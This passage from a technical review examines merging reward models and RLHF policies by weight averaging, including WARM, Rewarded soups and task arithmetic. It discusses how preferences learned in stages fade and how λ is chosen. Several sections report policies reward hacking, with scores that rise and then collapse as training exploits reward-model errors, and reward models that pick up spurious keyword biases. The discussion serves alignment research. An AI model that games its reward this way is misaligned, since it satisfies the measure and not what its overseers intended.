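The gains in accuracy were small. With two parents, the parents and merged models all scored between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The merged models met the connectivity condition, and they gained more when the parents differed more. An ensemble of the same two parents had nearly the same accuracy at each λ. Averaging up to ten models changed accuracy by about a percentage point, depending on which were included. Ramé and colleagues chose the order by ranking the ten on the same 92,000 comparisons, which probably inflates the merged models' accuracy slightly.

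### Flipped labels

To imitate careless annotators, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and trained the reward models again. These models agreed with about 90% of the unswapped training labels and 45% to 49% of the swapped ones. They erred on roughly 23% of unseen comparisons, so without memorisation they should have matched about 23% of the swapped labels. The remaining matches came from memorising wrong labels.

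Averaging the weights of two such models reduced this memorisation. The merged model agreed with fewer swapped labels than the ensemble, by several points for some pairs of parent models. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the untouched training labels. It was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, and more accurate by a point or two at most on the unfamiliar summaries. Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging weights leads to less memorisation and better generalisation than averaging predictions, and that the advantage grows with distance from the training data.

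### Effects on the policy

A fraction of a point of accuracy may still matter a great deal to a policy, because training exploits the reward model's errors. Ramé and colleagues tested this first with best-of-N selection, which generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Summaries selected by a merge of six reward models beat randomly chosen summaries up to 92.5% of the time. No single reward model or two-model ensemble selected summaries that beat the merge's more than half the time. In one of these tests, the reward model with the second-best accuracy selected better summaries than the most accurate one. Held-out accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness, and the same caution applies to measuring retention by accuracy alone.

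They then trained policies by reinforcement learning. To detect reward hacking, they scored the policies with a larger reward model that was not used in the training and that reached 80.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries. With every reward model used for training, the larger model's score rose at first and later collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the training reward model was merged from more parents, the collapse came later and the scores before it were higher.

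In the headline result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with the six-model merge won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model, with both policies taken at chosen points in training. According to the slides, the merge policy won 99.8% of comparisons against the model both had started from, and the single-model policy won 98.5%, so ordinary RLHF accounted for most of the improvement and merging added to it.

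Merging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The researchers suspect the peak did not rise because the last four models were individually the least accurate.

PaLM-L judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so they are a fair test of whether the policy satisfied the preferences it was trained on, but a weaker test of whether people would like the summaries. All of the experiments used only summarisation, which exposes a reward model to few of the conflicts that arise between training stages.

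### Why rare features fade

Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer reward model to explain the result on flipped labels. The first layer detects features of an answer, such as whether a summary covers the main point of the post. The second sets how much each detected feature adds to the score. Let f_j be 1 if a training run learned feature j and 0 if it did not, let p_j be the probability of learning it, and let z_j be the vector that represents the feature. The vectors are at right angles, so the features do not interfere with one another.

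Given enough data, the best second layer uses exactly the features that the first layer detects:

ω = Σ f_j z_j

An answer with label y, which is +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, then gets approximately the score

r = y × Σ f_j × f_j × |z_j|²

One f_j comes from the first layer and the other from the second. Since f_j is 0 or 1, f_j × f_j equals f_j, and its average over the many models of an ensemble is p_j:

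ensemble score = y × Σ p_j × |z_j|²

Weight averaging instead averages each layer first and multiplies afterwards. The averaged first layer detects feature j with strength p_j, and the averaged second layer weighs it by p_j as well:

merged score = y × Σ p_j² × |z_j|²

A feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the merged model, while a feature that 10% of runs learn has weights of 0.1 and 0.01. The common feature therefore outweighs the rare one by 9 to 1 in the ensemble and by 81 to 1 in the merged model.

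This helps against noise because a run can fit a swapped label only by learning some accidental detail of that comparison, and runs that see the data in different orders tend to learn different details. Most runs learn the features that make a summary good in general. Squaring the probabilities therefore suppresses the accidental details and leaves the general features almost intact.

Ramé and colleagues add that p would be raised to the power L in a network with L layers. If so, a feature that 90% of runs learned would keep only about 3% of its strength in a network of 32 layers. Their measurements rule out so large a loss, because merges and ensembles had nearly the same accuracy when the labels were clean. This is probably because the pre-trained model already detects most of the relevant features, and fine-tuning mainly changes how heavily it weights them. The squared probability is best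 read as showing the direction of the effect, whose size depends on how many layers had to change.

### Merged models and ensembles

Ramé and colleagues compared merging only with two-model ensembles, because larger ensembles took too much compute. In policy training, a two-model merge did better than a two-model ensemble. The policy trained with the ensemble began reward hacking early and reached a much lower control score. They did not compare the six-model merge with a six-model ensemble, so part of its lead may come from combining more models.

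Unlike merging, ensembles can combine reward models with different architectures, and a developer can treat disagreement among the members as a sign of uncertainty and subtract it from the reward. Ensembles need extra compute mostly during policy training, since an assistant usually answers users without consulting its reward model. A developer with only two stages could keep both reward models and use twice as much compute for scoring.

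Neither method removes an error that all the parents share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof of why ensembles help. If a reward model's scores are close to the true reward on the answers that the starting policy writes, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. As an ensemble includes more training runs, its average score converges to the average over runs, so it will still overrate long answers if every run does.

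*WARM* acknowledges the same limitation of weight averaging, using length as its example. In the simplified reward model, this happens because a feature with p = 1 keeps its full strength. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) confirmed it in an independent test with preference data in which the better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. The reward models learned to favour the keyword, and averaging them did not remove the bias.

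*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit for ensembles whose members had much less in common. It trained a policy on school mathematics problems with a reward that averaged the verdicts of four language models, each from a different family. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With more training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

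Independent tests of WARM remain scarce, partly because each needs several reward models. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compared its own method with baselines that included a six-model merge and three kinds of five-model ensemble. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, left WARM out of their comparison because it exceeded the budget for training one model. This matters less for preferences learned in stages, because a developer who has trained a reward model at each stage already has the models to merge.

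### What this implies for two stages

The feature account can be applied to preferences that arrive in stages, though it was not originally used this way. The following is inferred from the simplified two-layer model, and no experiment has tested it.

A new parent trained in parallel on the medical questions may never learn an old-only preference, such as refusing to help someone get into a neighbour's wifi. An equal average then halves both the first layer's detection of the feature and the second layer's weight on it, so the preference keeps 1/4 of its strength in the merged model, compared with 1/2 in an ensemble. A preference that both parents learned, such as favouring true statements, keeps its full strength either way.

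Averaging therefore weakens preferences that only the older models learned, just as it weakens noise. A feature that only one parent learned is probably an accident when all the parents share a dataset, but it may be what the developer wanted to keep when they come from different training stages.

A new parent trained in sequence may retain some or all of the preference. The table gives the weight of a preference that had a weight of 1 in the old model.

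| State of the preference in the new parent | Ensemble | Merged model | Ensemble at λ = 0.5 | Merged model at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At half strength in both layers | 1 − 0.75λ | (1 − 0.5λ)² | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Still detected, but no longer scored | 1 − λ | 1 − λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absent from both layers | 1 − λ | (1 − λ)² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Detected, but scored in the opposite direction | 1 − 2λ | 1 − 2λ | 0 | 0 |

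If sequential training has left the wifi preference intact, merging does not weaken it. If it has weakened both layers by half, the new parent alone gives the preference a weight of 0.25, and an equal merge raises that to 0.56. Averaging weights preserves the preference least well, compared with averaging scores, when neither layer of the new parent encodes it, which is most likely in parallel training.

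With a weight of 1/4, the refusal still scores higher than the helpful answer if nothing else separates them, so pairwise accuracy would not change. The ranking can reverse when another feature favours the helpful answer. Suppose both parents also reward an answer for addressing the request, with a weight of 0.4. The old model scores refusing the wifi request higher by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and an equal ensemble of parallel parents still scores it higher by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The merged model has a margin of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, so it scores the helpful answer higher.

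The choice of λ has to allow for this as well. In the dose questions, the new annotators reversed the old preference, so its weight is 1 − 2λ. With the same 0.4 in favour of addressing the request, the model switches to the careful answer once λ passes 0.3. The wifi refusal has to survive at the same λ:

- An ensemble of parallel parents keeps it up to λ = 0.6.
- A merge of parallel parents keeps it only up to about λ = 0.37.
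- A merge of sequential parents, with the preference at half strength in both layers of the newer one, keeps it up to about λ = 0.74.

Merging parallel parents thus leaves a range for λ of about 0.07, compared with 0.3 for the ensemble and 0.44 for the sequential merge. These figures are invented, but their ordering follows from the squares. The simplest check on a developer's own models is to score held-out old-only comparisons with both the merged model and an ensemble of the same parents. If the ensemble retains much more of the old preferences, averaging has damaged features that one parent lacked.

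### Matching the scales of the scores

The old and new reward models may also score answers on different scales. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, but the size of the differences between scores matters and depends on how consistent the labels are. By the formula for pooled labels in the first section, the best margin is 2.20 when 90% of annotators agree and 0.85 when 70% do.

Suppose that 90% of the old annotators preferred a refusal to the dose question and 70% of the new ones preferred the careful answer. The old margin is 2.20 and the new one is −0.85. If scores average along the line, the earlier formula puts the switch at

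λ* = 2.20 / (2.20 + 0.85) = 0.72

If a developer chose λ = 0.5 to give the stages equal influence, the assistant would still refuse. Longer training or a higher learning rate can also widen the margins, even when the annotators' preferences are the same.

A developer can correct the difference in scale by rescaling one model's final layer before averaging. A score is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs plus an offset, so multiplying the weights and offset by a positive constant multiplies every score by that constant and leaves every ranking unchanged. To choose the constant, the developer can run both reward models on the same answers and compare how widely their scores spread. In the example, multiplying the new model's final layer by 2.6 moves the switch to λ = 0.5. However, part of the difference in scale reflected real disagreement among the new annotators, and rescaling discards that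 information.

WARM largely avoided the problem by design. Its parent models all trained on the same labels for 10,000 steps and started with the same scoring layer. Reward models from different stages would share none of this unless the developer arranged it, for example by fitting one scoring layer on a mixture of comparisons before training either parent.

The scale of the scores also affects the policy after merging. The KL penalty from the first section limits how far the policy may move for a given reward. With penalty strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of choosing one answer over another by exp(gap / β), where gap is the difference between their scores. If merging cuts a preference to a quarter of its original scale, a gap of 2 becomes 0.5 and, with β = 1, the multiplier falls from 7.4 to 1.6. The merged reward model may therefore rank every test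 comparison for that preference correctly, even though the preference hardly influences the policy.

Ramé and colleagues found that the best penalty was weaker with merged reward models than with single ones. They attribute this to reduced hacking, which let the policy move further before doing so caused harm. Smaller score gaps in the merged model would also make a weaker penalty best, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

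### Merging reward models across domains

No published study appears to have merged reward models trained on successive preference datasets. Ramé and colleagues suggest this in their discussion, along with merging reward models from different groups of annotators, but did not try it. The closest experiments merge a reward model with a language model that has some other skill, and measure what the reward model gains and loses.

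Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, averaged a general reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with language models specialised in mathematics or programming. All the models came from the same pre-trained weights. The language models had learned no preferences and had no scoring layer, so the merged model kept the reward model's scoring layer. For their main results, they gave the language model a weight (λ) of 0.35.

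The table gives accuracy by category on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The last column gives a chat model's accuracy on school mathematics problems when the reward model picks one of its 16 answers to each.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Further training on a small mathematics set | 94.7 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 79.1 | 68.7 | 35.2 |
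| Merged with MetaMath (mathematics) | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | – |

Merging improved performance on mathematics by 11 to 17 points without new preference labels. Choosing λ requires a small validation set, which a developer could train on instead, so comparing merging with further training is useful. Training on the validation set raised accuracy on that set but barely changed anything else.

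Lin and colleagues report no significant degradation outside the target domains, but accuracy on the hard chat comparisons fell by 2 to 3 points in all three merges. Accuracy on ordinary chat and safety stayed within about a point of the original. Since the original scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, results in those categories are weak evidence of whether merging preserves a preference the reward model had learned well. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and the researchers recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. A Mistral-based reward model gained even more in mathematics, from 55.0% to 85.0%, and lost about a point in code.

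Lin and colleagues also measured the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers as λ increased. In mathematics the gap widened and then narrowed. In code, where the reward model had been better to begin with, the gap narrowed steadily, even though accuracy at λ = 0.35 was higher than before. This difference matters for policy training, but they did not train a policy with the merged reward models.

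In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, some of the same researchers (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on text with Llama 3.2 Vision, to transfer text preferences to a vision-language model. Both models descend from the same Llama 3.1 language model. The researchers merged the layers that both models have, and took the image-processing parts from the vision model and the scoring layer from the reward model. They did not train the merged model on comparisons involving images, but they used 400 such comparisons to choose the merging settings.

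They tested a plain weighted average against methods that use task vectors. One adds a fraction of each parent's task vector to the shared starting weights. Two others, TIES and DARE, first remove many entries from each task vector and rescale the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on VL-RewardBench, which tests preferences between answers about images, and on TextVQA, where the reward model picks one of eight answers to a question about text in an image.

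| Method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 |
| Plain average | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Adding task vectors | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| DARE, then adding task vectors | 59.7 | 58.8 |

The merged models used the images. When the researchers withheld them, the plain average's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 51.0% to 39.8%, and the other methods' accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points. Even with the images, though, the plain average was barely better than guessing, while task vectors did much better.

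Dilution may explain part of the difference, because an equal average halves whatever only one parent learned, in every layer. Adding task vectors at a strength of 1, the highest Li and colleagues tried, keeps each parent's changes in full. It also doubles any change that both parents made, so the merged model could overshoot if a developer's two stages largely agree. The best settings differed between benchmarks, and Li and colleagues stress the need for a good validation set.

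Merges that kept only 20% or 40% of the task vector entries still performed well. This suggests that many of the weight changes from fine-tuning are unnecessary for the preferences it teaches, and that discarding them could reduce interference between two stages of preference training. The study measured what the vision model gained from the text preferences, but its main benchmarks all involve images, so they do not measure how much of the reward model's original accuracy on text remained after merging.

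## Experiments on policies trained for different rewards

A developer can train a separate policy on each reward model and average the policies' weights, instead of merging the reward models and training one policy on the result. Rame and colleagues tested this in *Rewarded soups*, which also contains the quadratic analysis described earlier. They wanted to serve people who weigh the same goals differently, so their rewards represent opinions held at the same time. A developer can treat an old and a new stage as two such opinions and train their policies in parallel.

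### One policy for each reward

The developer trains one policy for each reward, starting every run from the same model, and then averages the policies' weights in many proportions. The developer scores each merged model on validation prompts, using the combination of rewards the eventual user cares about, and deploys the best one. With two rewards, λ is the second policy's share of the average, and trying another λ requires no further training.

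The baseline is to train a single policy on a weighted sum of the rewards,

(1 − μ) × R₁ + μ × R₂

where μ is the importance of the second reward. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning, and *reward-weighted retraining* is a plainer name for it. The developer has to fix μ before training, and every other value of μ needs another run. Unlike joint retraining on pooled comparisons, it lets the developer set the balance directly, and it needs the old reward model but not the old comparisons.

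Merging and retraining can each produce a range of models, which trace a curve on a graph with one reward on each axis. The *Pareto front* is the set of models for which raising one reward means lowering another. The experiments test whether merging achieves trade-offs as good as retraining does.

### Merging compared with retraining

Rame and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to follow instructions. They then trained the policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. Other reward models covered technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant. The answers were only 16 to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

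The merged models scored above the straight line between their parents, as linear mode connectivity requires, and their curve passed through the point reached by retraining on the equal sum of the rewards. For some tasks the researchers retrained at many values of μ and compared whole curves by *hypervolume*, which they define as the area between the curve and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The table includes an image-captioning task whose rewards, BLEU1 and ROUGE, are formulas that compare a caption's wording with captions written by people.

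| Task | Merging | Reward-weighted retraining |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The scales differ between tasks, so only scores within a row can be compared. Retraining scored about 8% higher on news, merging scored 1% higher on Reddit posts, and the two tied on captions. The scores come from the same reward models that the policies trained on, so they measure how well each method satisfies its rewards, not whether people would prefer the answers.

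The merged models' text stayed coherent. For a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the summary from the policy at λ = 0 described mobs killing suspected vampires, and the summary from the policy at λ = 1 mentioned only widespread panic and death. Summaries from the merged models at λ = 0.2 to 0.4 included the fact that the mobs had killed nine people, which was missing from both original policies' summaries.

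To test whether longer training would push the parent models too far apart to merge well, the researchers doubled the number of passes over the data, from 2 to 4 for news summaries and from 6 to 12 for captions. The merged models still did well, and the researchers concluded that a shared pre-trained start is the only condition for connectivity. Doubling the training on two tasks is not enough to establish that, and the fine-tuned language models described in the second section, which landed in separate low-loss regions, are evidence against it.

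Merging saves the most compute when a developer wants many trade-offs, because two training runs cover every λ. Rame and colleagues found that retraining needed many more than two runs to match merging on average over all possible preferences. The saving is much smaller for preferences learned in stages. The old policy already exists, so merging and reward-weighted retraining each take one new run, and the developer usually wants only one updated model. Merging still lets the developer choose λ after seeing the results, and it avoids running the old reward model during training.

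### Opposed rewards

Merging did worse than retraining when the rewards conflicted more strongly. Training for METEOR, another formula for scoring captions that also gives credit for synonyms, lowered the captions' scores on the other measures. When Rame and colleagues paired METEOR with BLEU1, reward-weighted retraining beat merging. When they paired BLEU4 with ROUGE, which are more alike, the merged models clearly did better.

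The same pattern held in image generation, where merging gave a better front than retraining for two reward models of visual taste. At λ = 0.1 and 0.2, the merged model even scored higher than the first parent on that parent's own training reward. When the researchers added a third reward, from a detector of unsafe images, retraining on all three scored higher than merging. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so its reward conflicted with the other two.

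The researchers offer two explanations for these losses. Policies trained on opposed rewards may end up further apart in weight space, which can break linear mode connectivity. Dissimilar curvatures may also be responsible, since the quadratic analysis shows that they weaken the guarantee for a single λ. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The remedy for distance is shorter training, while the remedy for dissimilar curvatures is a separate λ for each weight or a parent that lies off the line.

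Some evidence supports the second remedy. In captioning, interpolating through a policy retrained on the equal sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE gave a better front than interpolating between the two specialists alone. For the three image rewards, the researchers propose training on the sum of all three first and then specialising a copy for each reward, so that the parents share more training.

The captioning and image results suggest that, for preferences learned in stages, merging would come closer to retraining if the old and new preferences agreed on most of the new comparisons. It would fall behind as comparisons on which they conflicted, such as the dose questions, made up more of the dataset.

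### The claim about forgetting

In an appendix, Rame and colleagues write that their method "can continually include adjusted opinions while preventing forgetting of the old behaviours". They cite two studies in support, one by Stojanovski, Roth and Akata on interpolating the weights of pre-trained models as new tasks arrive, and one by Vander Eeckt on speech recognition. Neither is about human preferences. In their own language experiments, all the rewards were fixed from the start. Testing the claim would require training a policy on old preferences, training another after collecting new ones, and measuring the merged model on comparisons held out from the old preference data.

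The method keeps the old policy in storage, and setting λ = 0 restores it exactly. But users talk to the merged model, where the old reward trades off against the new one. In captioning, each training reward moved steadily between its values under the two policies as λ changed, so giving any weight to one policy lowered the other's reward. With equal weights, the first policy's share falls from a half to a third when a third policy is added, and to a fifth with five.

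One captioning experiment comes closer to a staged test. The starting network had already been trained on the CIDEr reward, and four copies of it were then trained further, one each on BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE and METEOR. Equally averaging the weights of all five networks produced a model that scored higher than the starting network on every measure except CIDEr. All five rewards measure similarity to captions written by people, so the result is only weak evidence about stages whose rewards conflict.

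### Combining predictions while the model writes

Merging policies also has a rival that needs no retraining. Instead of averaging weights, a developer can keep every policy and combine their predictions each time the model chooses its next token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derived how to do this from the KL penalty. With penalty strength β and starting model π₀, the best possible policy for reward R_i gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

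π_i(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( R_i(x, y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Raising two such policies to the powers 1 − μ and μ and multiplying them gives

π₁^(1−μ) × π₂^μ ∝ π₀ × exp( ((1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂) / β )

The right-hand side is the best possible policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The product of the two policies is therefore the target of reward-weighted retraining, and the share is μ. In practice, the method picks the token with the highest product at each step, which only approximates choosing the best whole answer. Shi and colleagues also bound the shortfall when the policies are imperfect.

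They prove that averaging weights has no such guarantee. For the KL penalty and most of its alternatives, one can construct rewards, a network and a starting policy for which no average of the parents' weights is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. The proof doesn't establish how common such failures are. Merging and combining predictions are identical in the special case where the policies differ only in a final linear layer. Merging fails badly when one policy is a copy of the other with the signs of both the query and key weights reversed in an attention layer. This reversal, a simple case of the attention symmetry described earlier, leaves the outputs unchanged, but an equal average of the two policies sets those weights to zero. Two policies trained briefly from the same start are unlikely to differ in this way, so the example is mainly a warning about merging models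 of unknown origin.

The researchers compared the methods on policies based on Llama 2 7B. When they weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally, combining predictions achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging, and it also beat merging on each pair of these rewards. Reward-weighted retraining did better than combining predictions at balancing harmlessness with humour.

Combining predictions requires running every policy for each token, although storing the policies as adapters on one shared model reduces the memory needed. However, the policies can differ in size as long as they split text into tokens in the same way. In one test, the researchers combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two general 13-billion-parameter models. Giving the models equal shares nearly halved the score on a coding test, from 41.7 for the coding model alone to 22.0. Giving the coding model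 a 75% share raised the score to 45.1, and this combination also did better than the coding model on reasoning and mathematics while producing far less toxic text.

### When λ should differ from the preference

Rame and colleagues found in captioning that setting λ equal to μ, the importance of the second reward, came close to the best result. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small counterexample. Their model has two weights, x and y. If one reward is old and the other new, they are

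R_old = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R_new = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

In the example, the best weights are (1, 1) for the old reward and (3, −1) for the new one. If the rewards matter equally, the best weights are (2, −0.6), but an equal merge gives (2, 0). One proposal is to train each parent on a mixture of the rewards instead of one alone. If one parent trains on 60% of the old reward and 40% of the new, and the other on the reverse, their equal merge is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best weights.

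The table also includes two cases that don't come from a published source. The first keeps the original parents but uses the best λ. The second is for preferences learned in stages, where the old parent was trained before the new reward existed. In this case, only the new parent is trained on a mixture of rewards, 30% old and 70% new.

| Method | Final weights | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward parents, λ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
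| Single-reward parents, best λ (0.71) | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Both parents on mixtures, λ = 0.5 | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| Only the new parent on a mixture, best λ (0.85) | (2.19, −0.54) | −2.65 |
| Reward-weighted retraining | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

Choosing a better λ closes about 70% of the gap between the equal merge and retraining, so the counterexample is mostly an argument against setting λ to the preference and only partly one against merging. The new reward is steeper along the line between the parents, so λ should be larger, as in the quadratic analysis. Mixing some of the old reward into the new parent's training closes most of the remaining gap. This requires the old reward model and some suitable prompts, but no old comparisons.

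For full-size models, Xie and colleagues trained each parent mainly on one reward, with a share b of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and gave the other reward the rest. They choose λ so that the merged mixture matches the user's preference, which for two rewards means

λ = (μ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

With b = 0.7, a preference of μ = 0.5 gives λ = 0.5, and μ = 0.7 gives λ = 1. A user who cares only about the second reward gets λ = 1.75, which lies well beyond the second parent.

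They tested this on Llama 2 7B, again using hypervolume but defined so that larger is better.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging single-reward policies | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| Combining predictions | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Preferences written into the prompt | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Merging mixed-reward policies | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

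Merging mixed-reward policies beat merging single-reward ones on all three pairs. Part of the gain may come from an extra step that moves the merged weights further from the starting model, by an amount chosen on validation data. Combining predictions did only marginally better than ordinary merging on two pairs and worse on the third, a much weaker result than Shi and colleagues reported. Xie and colleagues evaluated only with reward models and GPT-4, and they acknowledge the lack of human evaluation.

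Two other studies found problems with using preferences directly as merging coefficients. In the two-model experiments in *Pareto Merging* (2024), rewarded soups gave a wide range of models but did notably poorly in the middle of the range, where most users would want to be. *RecSoup* (2026), a method for recommender systems, trains a small component to turn preferences into merging coefficients. Removing this component and using the preferences themselves consistently lowered hypervolume.

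*Spectral Souping* (2026) makes the mixing linear by design. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer, so that reward k equals ψ · v_k, where ψ is the list of features and v_k is the list of weights reward k gives them. Then the weights for a mixture of rewards are the same mixture of the v_k, with no assumption about connectivity. Such features are hard to find. They can be learned by minimising the error in reconstructing mixed rewards, though searching for them among the layers of an existing language model and strengthening them through adapters is more practical. The method can also mix the adapters inside those layers, but these averages pass through later nonlinear layers, so the guarantee would again depend on the parents being close.

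### Mixing data or merging models

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with joint retraining on pooled preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested 12 merging methods that need no further training against 3 ways of mixing data, using 10 preference datasets and two families of language models. They conclude that merging is better overall. Their own merging method scored 2% to 5% higher than data mixing and 1% to 3% higher than earlier merging methods, which suggests that the earlier methods were only slightly ahead of data mixing.

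The method splits each layer's task vector into directions ordered by size, keeps the largest, and adjusts the directions from different models so they interfere less with each other. It also gives a model more influence in layers where some of its weights had unusually large changes, on the assumption that small changes are mostly noise. It keeps 20% to 80% of the directions in each layer, and a larger share where most weights barely changed.

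They developed the method after finding that errors from noisy preference labels accumulated as they merged more models. They had merged 3, 6, 9 or 12 models, with one to four trained for each goal. This seems to contradict WARM, where averaging reward models suppressed wrong labels that individual models had memorised. The results probably differ because WARM divides each parent's changes by the number of parents, while this kind of merging adds the task vectors together, so each model's errors are added in full. A developer who adds a task vector after every stage would face the same problem.

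The comparison is closer to the choice developers face than the comparison in *Rewarded soups* is, because it starts from preference data. But the datasets represent different goals that were all available at once, and a model trained for honesty is not an older version of one trained for helpfulness. The comparison therefore tests whether merging can balance several goals, but not how well merging retains an earlier judgment that later annotators never mention.

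### Beyond the parents

λ can be below 0 or above 1. At λ = 1.5, for example, the merged model lies past the new parent by half the distance between the two parents. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correctness vs Efficiency* on models trained to solve programming competition problems.

The researchers trained separate policies from the same starting model. Each policy received a reward of 1 if its program passed a set of tests and 0 otherwise, and only the set of tests varied. The loosest reward used tests with inputs shorter than 100, which slow programs can pass, and the strictest used every test. On hard problems, the policies trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory, but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved barely changed.

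Merging the loose and strict policies reproduced the same trade-off without the intermediate training runs. The trade-off continued when λ, the strict policy's weight in the merge, went below 0 or above 1. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5 and fell at more extreme values, as the model increasingly ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one. At λ = 2, the larger model's correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on the 141 problems that both solved.

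The solve rate stayed flat as λ varied, but the set of solved problems changed substantially. The models solved 24% of the hard problems at every value of λ, 29% at none, and 47% at only some. The sets solved at neighbouring values overlapped by more than 80%, and those at the two extremes by about 55%. An updated model could therefore keep its average accuracy on old comparisons while getting many of them newly wrong and others newly right. A developer checking a merge should count the individual comparisons that changed from right to wrong.

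The rewards in this experiment come from automatic tests, not people, and any program that satisfies a stricter reward also satisfies the looser ones. Human preferences rarely differ this neatly along one axis. Zheng and colleagues also averaged two policies optimised for different ways of sampling answers. Interpolating between them worked well, but extrapolating added little.

### Who sets λ

λ determines whose judgments prevail when annotators disagree. On a contradicted comparison, a merged reward model has to side with one group or the other.

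Merging policies can produce a compromise between them. As a hypothetical example, suppose the old policy refuses a dose question 95% of the time and the new policy refuses it 5% of the time. If the merged policy behaved like a combination of their predictions, the formula for combining policies gives refusal rates of 76% at λ = 0.3, 50% at λ = 0.5 and 24% at λ = 0.7. At λ = 0.5, anyone asking the question would have even odds of a refusal, which neither group of annotators asked for.

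An equal λ does not give both groups equal influence either, because of the differences in curvature and score scale described earlier. Choosing λ on validation data makes the balance depend on whose comparisons those data contain. If 80% of the comparisons come from the new stage, the best λ will favour the new annotators. The people who assemble the validation set are therefore making a choice about values, even if they regard it as a technical one. Outsiders would learn more if the merged model's accuracy on each group's held-out comparisons were published than if λ were.

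Rame and colleagues see the ability to choose λ after training as an advantage. Under reward-weighted retraining, engineers commit to a trade-off before anyone can see its effects, and the annotators are often a small group that does not represent the people affected. With merging, those people could compare several merged models and choose among them. Users could also set λ for themselves, but the researchers warn that such personalisation could reinforce people's biases and polarise public debate. They suggest limiting the choice to mixtures of policies trained on carefully inspected rewards.

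When preferences shift, the developer can change λ and evaluate the result without further training. This works if the new preference is a different balance of things the parents already learned, such as a little more caution and a little less helpfulness. If annotators start asking for something new, such as dose limits adjusted for a child's weight, it may be missing from every mixture of the old parents, and the developer would then have to train another parent. Changing λ also shifts every preference at once, including the refusal of the wifi request.

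### Removing a behaviour with a negative coefficient

The merging formula can be rewritten as

merged weights = old weights + λ × (new weights − old weights)

A negative λ moves the merged model away from the new parent, which should reduce anything undesirable that parent learned. To use this, one trains a copy of the model to do the unwanted thing, takes its task vector, and subtracts a fraction of that vector from the original weights. This requires examples of the unwanted behaviour but none of the behaviour that should replace it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists toxic text, demographic bias and restricted knowledge as possible targets.

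*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead was worse on both measures. In captioning, Rame and colleagues similarly found that a negative coefficient could lower a chosen reward.

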